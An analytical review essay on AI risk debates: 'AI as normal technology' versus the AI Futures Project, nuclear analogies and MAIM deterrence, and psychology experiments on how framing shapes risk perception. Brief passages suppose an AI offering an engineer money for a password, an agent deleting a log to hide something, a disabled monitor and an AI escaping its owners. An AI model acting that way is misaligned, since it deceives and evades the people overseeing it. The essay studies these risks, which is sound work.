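Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some measures against superintelligence make other risks worse. They mainly criticise nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. These policies include licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

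Policies that try to keep AI models scarce leave fewer companies in the market and give each one more power. Many products then depend on the same few models, so a single flaw exposes all of them, much as worms spread across Windows computers in the 2000s. Only those companies' own researchers have the access needed for safety research. If somebody leaks a model anyway, a society that relied on scarcity has few other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor think such policies would eventually fail, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper.

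Narayanan and Kapoor would put resilience first, meaning the capacity to take a shock and keep working. Most of their proposals should help however AI develops, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government. Others, such as encouraging open models and spreading authority among several regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They acknowledge this and recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

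An established company can afford a licence more easily than a newcomer can, so even a sincere warning from its chief executive may support rules that protect the company's position. A legislator can examine that effect without guessing whether the executive is sincere, which makes it a more useful concern than the company's motives.

### The case that AI is abnormal

The fullest reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and quickly becomes superintelligent. The group expected such a process to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce systems that would make any list of AI's limits obsolete.

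The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. There was still no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update, and millions of people resumed using it when it returned.

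These surveys are weak evidence of economic effects, because they count a doctor who asks one question a month as a user. For safety, though, careless adoption matters more than productivity, and the examples show that people don't always wait for cautious institutions to approve a tool. The AI Futures Project also expects the most important early adopters to be AI companies. They are expert users under little regulation, so they could automate much of their own research while hospitals were still running trials.

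In its reply on control, the AI Futures Project compares email filters and access limits to ordinary cybersecurity, which can stop a fraudster but not a determined national intelligence service. An intelligence agency also has to make sure that its own employees aren't working for the enemy, which is roughly the problem of alignment. The comparison works only if AI becomes as capable as an intelligence service. Even then, the project accepts that downstream defences are useful for gaining time.

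The AI Futures Project also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor exaggerate the conflict between the two kinds of safety policy. A treaty under which the United States and China both slowed down could reduce the concentration of power as well as the risk of misalignment. This is a fair objection to treating all limits on AI as one policy, although such a treaty would still need an enforcer. The two sides also disagree about which concerns get more research. Narayanan and Kapoor want more money for questions that matter if AI is normal, while the AI Futures Project says that papers on such concerns already outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least 10 to 1 at major conferences.

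### What the two sides agree on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by authors from both sides. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, which they defined as systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if such systems arrived within a decade, the results would not be normal at all.

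Much of the statement in Asterisk consists of policy recommendations. Because alignment is unsolved, it recommends treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and not relying on alignment as the only defence. It opposes giving current systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. It also calls for developers to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and for governments to watch for a secret, rapid improvement in AI capabilities. Somebody who worries only about ordinary failures could support all of these recommendations, which weakens the idea that the two concerns must compete for attention.

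### The predictions in late 2026

The joint statement also predicts that in early 2029 the world will look basically as it did in 2025, and that AI will not be able to discover new science independently. None of its authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris.

AI has progressed quickly since then. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people, doubled about every seven months from 2019 and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. That raises yearly growth from a little over threefold to between eightfold and sixteenfold. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem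 in mathematics.

A person took part in that proof, so the prediction about independent discovery isn't strictly wrong yet, but it now looks doubtful. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof without waiting for patients to recover or factories to be ready. The speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore hardly apply there.

AI research is a more important test for their argument. They expected this research to be automated gradually, and they have acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. According to Williams, the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models had improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because AI helped develop them. This is far from an intelligence explosion, but it is evidence for the process the AI Futures Project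 predicted.

Forecasters who doubted rapid progress have also done badly on some questions. In 2022, a group with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it got one in July 2025. Among those who expected faster progress, three people who wrote *AI 2027* pushed back their median estimates for strong AGI between April and November 2025, one from 2028 to 2030, another from 2031 to 2035 and the third from 2031 to 2033.

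None of this refutes the central prediction that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because the essay is less than two years old. A test that could be settled sooner comes from a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, who reports that Narayanan would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Whether one now does depends on how often an assistant can fail and still count as working, so a fair test would have to set the acceptable failure rate in advance. An assistant that books the right flight 95 times in 100 is useful to a traveller who checks the ticket, but a company couldn't leave it unsupervised.

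Narayanan and Kapoor expect in their essay that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This prediction is harder to test than it looks. An AI that won debates or raised more money for charity wouldn't refute it, since people often give willingly. Even if the prediction holds, it provides only limited protection, because an AI might not need to persuade anyone to act against their interests. It could offer an engineer money for a password, and the engineer might reasonably think the deal a good one.

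Williams, who is sympathetic to the sceptics, concludes that their best arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to plan for what follows the world they describe, and compare trying to do so to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project answers that a danger 50 years away would still affect people's children, and that governments often regret starting late, as with climate change and antibiotic resistance.

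### When familiar failures hide a new one

A focus on ordinary failures can also lead people to neglect other risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They don't count nuclear war as speculative, because that uncertainty comes from how events will unfold.

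The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters face both kinds of uncertainty in both cases. It adds that some risks Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously, such as the erosion of social trust, are speculative in the same way, since nobody has a precise model of them either. The second point is convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that earlier technologies have already damaged trust, so the risk is more than a guess. But they also accept that leading AI models have shown some deception, which by the same standard should count as early evidence of misalignment.

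Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extrapolated the rapid spread of the virus, from "base-raters", who trusted that very bad scenarios seldom happen. Base-raters are right most of the time, but they were badly wrong about the pandemic. American regulators made the opposite mistake before Three Mile Island, when preparing for a dramatic failure led them to neglect a small leak. We can't tell from one pandemic how often the base-raters' reasoning fails, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions a false alarm, the Halley's Comet scare of 1910.

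The same thing could happen in an AI incident review. Suppose an AI agent deletes a log, and the reviewer finds that an engineer had given it too much access. The reviewer corrects the permission and records a configuration error. That is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the agent deleted the log. If the agent was hiding something, a later version may find another way to do so, and the incident record will contain only what look like unrelated configuration errors. The reviewer could avoid this by recording what the agent did with the access as well as how it got it.

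Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to change course if the evidence changes is sensible for choices that a government can reverse, such as how many regulators it has. It helps less with open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Licensing may also be hard to reverse once it has made a few companies rich enough to defend it.

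## Nuclear history as a guide to AI policy

The nonproliferation policies that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise are named after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Analysts have also compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over at least fifty others (*The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

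*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their reference lists for more. She included works that dealt mainly with AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on a nuclear case or theory in more than a passing way, and made recommendations about AI. The works address four problems: how to govern a transformative technology early on, how to manage rivalry between states, how to design international institutions, and how to regulate safety domestically.

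Hatz argues that most uses of the nuclear analogy don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. This is her reply to critics, who often dismiss the analogy because the two technologies differ so much. Deterrence theory gives researchers concepts for describing a rivalry, including how an AI rivalry would differ. Failed nuclear policies serve as warnings. The physicist Niels Bohr's serious proposal to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control of atomic energy makes equally bold proposals for AI easier to discuss. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but her selection rules favour it. Researchers who thought the analogy worthless would have had little reason to search nuclear history for recommendations, so they probably wrote few of the 43 works.

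### Each precedent points to a different failure

Comparing AI development to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, draws attention to racing and secrecy. The Americans raced partly because they feared a Nazi bomb. But according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided in June 1942 against a sprint because his advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the war. The American sprint produced the bomb sooner but wasn't needed to deter him. A government that overestimates a rival's AI programme could likewise take unnecessary risks.

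Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. Toby Ord, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, concludes that AI developers can't leave safety research until just before they build a powerful system. He argues that even with wartime security, their main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for the research. Gibbons warns that the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people, much as an American president can order a nuclear launch alone.

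The Baruch Plan is the main example of failed international control. In 1946 the United States proposed giving an international body control of the raw materials for bombs and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, infer that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. They think the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Their argument is relevant to OpenAI's request for a US-led coalition on AI safety, which Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*. China would have reason to ask whether it could join as an equal.

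OpenAI's leaders had made a different proposal in 2023, for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material into weapons. United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres also proposed an equivalent (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). People who use the IAEA as a model worry about cheating, such as a state secretly training a forbidden AI system. Most of the analyses in Hatz's review stress the limits of the IAEA comparison. The agency has struggled to enforce its own rules, and inspectors would find software much harder to track than uranium.

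Researchers who study nuclear power stations worry about a licensed, well-meaning operator who makes a mistake. They want developers to show that certain risks stay below a set threshold, and to decide in advance which incidents they must report. Some also draw on nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident and requires insurance. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, but that commission's record before Three Mile Island shows that a regulator with these powers can still prepare for a different accident from the one that happens.

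*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, favours a comparison with nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and cause famine far from the war. It likens this to AI-driven disinformation and polarisation spreading through society, which is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. Calling AI "the new nuclear" therefore doesn't specify which failure to prevent.

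### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Two nuclear powers are in mutual assured destruction (MAD) when each could devastate the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither gains by attacking first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose an AI version called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missile strikes on data centres. Each state is deterred from making such a bid because it expects this response.

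Hendrycks and colleagues borrow several ideas from the Cold War. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable, and MAIM likewise requires states to leave their AI projects open to sabotage. They recommend remote sites for data centres, just as Cold War planners placed missile silos away from cities. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, as a precedent for letting rivals see what a project is doing. But they oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because rivals would try to stop it.

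*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* helps to explain why an AI race might need such a threat. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a nuclear standoff uses V for the value of winning, π for the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D for the damage from a nuclear war and I for the initial cost. Striking first breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the prize must be worth at least

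V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With invented values of 10 for I, 1,000 for D and one half for π, V* is 1,020. Doubling D raises V* to 2,020, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the paper's model of an AI race, the winner dominates everyone else and the loser can't retaliate, so a state that waits doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely. Under MAIM, rivals would supply the missing threat by acting before anyone has won.

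Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and doubt that AI meets any of them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard, because a state retaliates after an attack under MAD but acts first to stop an AI project under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical".

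| Condition for nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's doubt about AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's position |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | Progress is gradual, with no equivalent of a missile launch | Fully automated AI research is one red line, and some ambiguity can help |
| Visible threat | Developers could hide or disperse their computers | Frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground |
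| Known attacker | An AI attack could imitate another country's methods | The threat of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
| Retaliatory forces survive | Nobody knows what an advanced AI attack could destroy | MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation |
| The response works | Owners could rebuild data centres or move the training | Chip supply chains are fragile and most labs have lax security |
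| Weapons stay under control | An AI system might escape its owners | Even allies would then have reason for grave concern |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in terms of MAIM | Security agencies are already alert to the stakes |

MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, which answers the objections about tracing attackers and surviving a first strike but also makes MAD's long record poor evidence for it. Hendrycks and Khoja offer American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a closer precedent. But the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so threats alone had not settled the matter, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas China and the United States both do. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might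 therefore accept the risk of American dominance rather than attack a data centre.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a different problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that stops its project gives up roughly what it would lose in an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and that rivals have a 90 percent chance of stopping the project. Continuing is worth 10 in expectation and stopping is worth nothing, so the state will continue unless an attack would cause more than about 11 in damage beyond the loss of the project. Fear of a wider war might be enough to deter it, but MAIM would then depend on the escalation it is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still slow a determined state and push it towards less dangerous methods.

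MAIM also requires spies to recognise a dangerous project early enough to stop it. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that automated AI research could move from the red line to superintelligence within days or weeks, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years. If Abecassis is right, sabotage has to start much earlier, against projects that look like ordinary commercial research. States might also protect their projects better, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence could then depend entirely on missile threats.

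Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a nearly opposite lesson from the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would make AI infrastructure more resilient so that rivals gain less by attacking it. Cold War deterrence partly supports both approaches, because it combined vulnerable cities with well-protected weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues treat an AI project as vulnerable, like a city, while Frelinger and Mueller treat it more like a protected missile submarine. Which comparison is right depends on what AI projects will be able to do, so history can't settle the question.

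### Failures that the comparison can hide

AI is general-purpose software, and nuclear technology also has civilian uses. But even a crude nuclear bomb gives a state enormous power, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that comparing the two therefore puts too much emphasis on weapons. An analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a type of weapon that inspectors can count and cap. People who make this error may overlook failures in everyday products that no treaty on superweapons would catch, such as a hospital tool missing cases of sepsis.

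*Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) contrasts AI with the Manhattan Project, since private firms now provide most of the money and hold most of the intellectual property. A strategist who pictures two governments facing each other can miss a company that skips tests to beat a domestic competitor. Cold War treaties also offer little guidance on agreements between companies. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI labs to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards before each increase in capability. Such an agreement would still require someone to check that each lab complied.

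Verifying limits on advanced AI would be difficult. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, favour controlling advanced chips but acknowledge that chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect. Anyone who steals a trained model can copy it without repeating the training. Baker, who studied nuclear arms control, thinks verification could be manageable if governments prepare early and focus on hardware. But even a perfect count of chips wouldn't reveal whether a model was misaligned or whether its developer had switched off a monitor. Because a bomb has no goals and can't launch itself, the nuclear comparison makes this gap easy to miss.

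Governments don't share a view of the danger from AI. The destruction of Hiroshima gave them a common reference point for nuclear weapons, but AI has had no equivalent. A government that waits for one may respond too late to a gradual loss of human influence and learn little from incidents that seem trivial compared with a nuclear explosion.

### Did officials act on the comparison?

American officials have compared AI development to the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons records. His department later posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. The comparison influenced policy only if officials would have decided differently without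 it. Records of their discussions would be the best evidence. Without those, one can check whether the actions a policy requires depend on the comparison.

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) launched the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up science with AI. Its opening section calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison doesn't appear again. The remaining sections direct the Department of Energy to:

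- combine government computers, data and AI models in a shared platform for scientists;
- list at least 20 research challenges within 60 days;
- try to show the platform working on at least one challenge within 270 days, if funds are available;
- set rules for partnerships with companies and report on progress every year.

None of these instructions requires a secret weapons programme or a race to superintelligence, and they would make equal sense without the opening. The department may have received the job partly because it grew out of the Manhattan Project, but its laboratories also own the supercomputers. The comparison in this order looks mostly decorative. A commentary from CAFE objects that such rhetoric makes people who question the policy seem naive about the threat. That political effect could be real, but budgets and votes would be better evidence of it than the text of the order.

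Arguments for controlling chips rely heavily on the comparison with nuclear weapons. Uranium controls work because bomb-makers need a scarce physical material. Supporters of chip controls looked for a similar bottleneck in AI and found that one Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz reviews, takes its structure from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". O'Keefe's plan would give participating countries a share of AI's benefits and restrict supplies to countries that don't join.

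It is much less clear that the nuclear comparison caused the export controls on chips. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before O'Keefe, Sastry and Hendrycks published these arguments, and it had limited exports of militarily useful computers during the Cold War. The controls have also worked less well than the comparison would suggest. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Hatz notes that European lawmakers drew on product safety law for the AI Act, so governments have had models other than the nuclear one.

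### What an analogy can establish

Nuclear weapons emerged only once, so nobody can test whether a fairer Baruch Plan would have succeeded in the 1940s. Historians blame the plan's failure on Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic politics and fears about sovereignty, but they can't tell from one case how much each mattered. Researchers could use the case to form a hypothesis, such as that rivals reject agreements that preserve a leader's advantage, and then test it on many other treaties.

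Even for nuclear deterrence, the historical record gives only a weak estimate of risk. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If the chance were the same every year and independent of earlier years, this record would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an annual risk as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, the odds of a nuclear attack within 20 years would be roughly even. The record is even weaker evidence about MAIM, which nobody has tried and which would work differently.

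Policymakers can make better use of the analogy by identifying when a nuclear policy would suit AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recommends considering nuclear-style international control if AI could cause serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. If AI is dangerous but easily accessible, he thinks the rules for genetic engineering may be a better model. Policymakers can check these conditions as the technology changes. Chip controls make sense while dangerous models need enormous data centres, but would lose much of their value if a small laboratory could train one.

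## Experiments on how framing changes what people notice

Engineers often study how a reactor or a car could fail by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes into branches. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people mostly don't notice when a fault tree leaves out important causes. This suggests that people who learn about AI from a list of its dangers may also overlook what the list omits.

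### A car that won't start

In an experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) showed students a fault tree of reasons a car won't start. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures that delayed a trip by at least a minute came from each branch. One group saw six named causes and a seventh branch, "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named causes removed. The researchers warned every group that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

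Students who saw a shorter tree should have added the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems". The last row of the table shows what the figure for that category would then have been, based on the answers of students who saw the full tree.

| Percent of failures attributed to | Full tree (93 students) | Without starting, ignition and mischief (29 students) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26 students) |
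|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| All other problems, if students had allowed for the omissions | – | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The causes missing from the first shortened tree accounted for 39 percentage points, but "all other problems" rose by only about 6. The students therefore moved 16 percent of the missing probability to that category, where it belonged, and spread the rest over the causes they could see. With the other shortened tree, they moved 28 percent. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail.

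The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics averaging about 15 years of experience. Mechanics who saw the full tree gave 44.1 percent to the starting system, ignition, mischief and "all other problems" together. Those who saw the tree without the three named causes gave only 21.5 percent to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41 percent of the missing probability to "all other problems", compared with 16 percent for students who saw the same tree. But the mechanics still failed to move more than half of it, and the groups were small, with 13 mechanics in one and 16 in the other.

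In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of the 1978 paper), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein report that people gave a cause more weight when a fault tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Adding detail within the branches had only small effects. If the same holds for AI risks, a classification that lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and persuasion separately but puts every organisational failure under one heading could make organisational failures look less important than they are.

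### Why people overlook the missing causes

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether the effect arises because participants assume that whoever drew the tree knew about cars and included the main causes. They varied how credible the tree's cover story was and could trace none of the effect to credibility. Part of it came from availability, the tendency to judge a cause as common when examples come easily to mind. Ambiguity also contributed, because some faults fit more than one branch. For instance, a person who sees no ignition branch might remember loose wires but count them as battery faults.

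*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* offers another explanation: people start by giving every listed category the same probability, then adjust too little. Someone who did only the first step would give "all other problems" one seventh of the failures in the full tree and one quarter in a tree with four branches, whichever causes were missing. That is a rise of 11 percentage points, roughly midway between the students' rises of 6 and 15. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four older studies of this related effect with 603 Americans. They found it in scenarios from three of the four, though it was weaker than originally reported. The general result is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the effect in a small 1978 experiment does not reliably indicate its size elsewhere.

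*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), a study of experts and laymen, found that people who knew more about the subject allowed for more of the missing causes, though not all of them. It also found that asking people to think of many further causes could backfire, because they gave "all other problems" a lower share than people who had to think of only a few. They found the longer task harder and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that such causes were rare. The effect occurred mainly in people who knew little about the subject, so a workshop that asks newcomers to name ten neglected AI risks might leave them more confident that the usual list is complete.

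Doctors make the same mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half judged the probability of two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 percent. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave these three and "none of the above" a combined 69 percent, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, fell from 31 to 16 percent.

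The doctors might have read the extra names as a hint that those diagnoses were likely. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute but doubt that it explains everything. They asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv to estimate how likely a man with a heart attack was to die in a particular period, and gave each physician one of four periods. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other periods, so they had little reason to take their own as a hint. The average estimates for the four periods still added up to 164 percent.

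The list of possibilities also changed people's decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. All the students read that many diagnoses were possible. Half saw only sinusitis as an example, while the others also saw four serious conditions, such as an infection inside the skull. Of the students who saw the longer list, 32 percent recommended a brain scan, compared with 20 percent of the others. A safety team with a short list of dangers could likewise skip a test that would have found a fault.

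None of these experiments concerned AI, but they suggest a precaution for comparing AI risks. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities described in similar detail. Comparing "AI takes over the world" with "other accidents" gives the first an advantage before anyone looks at the evidence. A fairer comparison would divide "other accidents" into items such as a disabled monitor, a leaked model or a mistaken instruction that nobody checks.

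### Do vivid dangers push out common ones?

Easily remembered dangers tend to seem more frequent than they are. Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to estimate how many people died of each of 41 causes. The participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, but disease killed about 15 times as many. Two newspapers, in Oregon and Massachusetts, had printed more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. The participants' errors closely followed the newspapers' coverage, but Slovic and colleagues point out that readers' interests may also have influenced what the newspapers covered.

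They also warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely. In the 1970s, leading researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, publicly raised the remote possibility of dangerous contamination. They soon regretted it because the most frightening scenarios attracted the most publicity. This gives reason to expect that talk of extinction from AI will make people more afraid of it. For such talk to be a distraction, it would also have to make people less concerned about the harm AI already does.

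In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in the title in three experiments with 10,800 people. They wrote down their predictions in advance and recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

| Study | Date in 2024 | Participants | Main ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the United States | AI's capability to cause each outcome |
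| 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom | How likely each outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be |
| 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the United States | Capability, likelihood and impact |

In each study, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Another group read five about immediate harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

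The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The results for immediate harms were less consistent. The p-values in the next table, adjusted for the many comparisons Hoes and Gilardi made, show how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers commonly look for a value below 0.05.

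| Rating of immediate harms | Study and scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Study 1, five points | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Study 3, five points | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Study 3, ten points | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Study 2, ten points | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Study 3, ten points | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Study 2, ten points | −0.42 | 0.051 |
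| Impact | Study 3, ten points | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes points towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about existential threats thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, a result that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger Study 3 didn't reproduce this result, which on its own could have been a warning sign. Working back from Study 3's unadjusted p-values gives a likely range for the change in each ten-point rating. That range excludes a fall of more than about 0.2 points, so a large effect of this kind is improbable.

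Participants in every group of Study 3 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of both as roughly equal, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. Perhaps a ten-point scale is too narrow to show how much worse extinction is, or people find extinction hard to compare with other harms. Either way, few participants seem to have weighed existential risk by multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss.

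The experiment was a weaker test of what people notice, because participants rated harms that the questionnaire named for them, and in Study 3 they rated every category. Someone who had forgotten about biased hiring software while reading about extinction would remember it on seeing the question. An open question, such as "What worries you about AI?", would better test whether the headlines had made people forget other harms.

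Ratings also don't force anyone to choose, because a person can rate every danger highly. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank risks or support a petition, but their test of distraction uses the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes states the result more carefully than the paper's title does, concluding that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

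### Which messages make people want to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a message test from October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out which warnings would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent had to pick the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times.

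Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary says it performed worst in all of them. Older people and Trump voters responded most to messages about weapons of mass destruction.

The test came from campaigners at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, who want public pressure for stricter AI policy. They are promoting a strategy of winning support for rules through worries about jobs and children, then using the same rules, such as independent audits, against catastrophic risks. But they take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail.

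The method measures only relative appeal, so some theme has to come last even if all 18 messages would persuade people to act. There was no control group that read no messages, and nobody checked whether respondents later signed a petition. Three messages are also a small sample for each theme. One message, about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. A better-written warning about extinction might also have scored higher.

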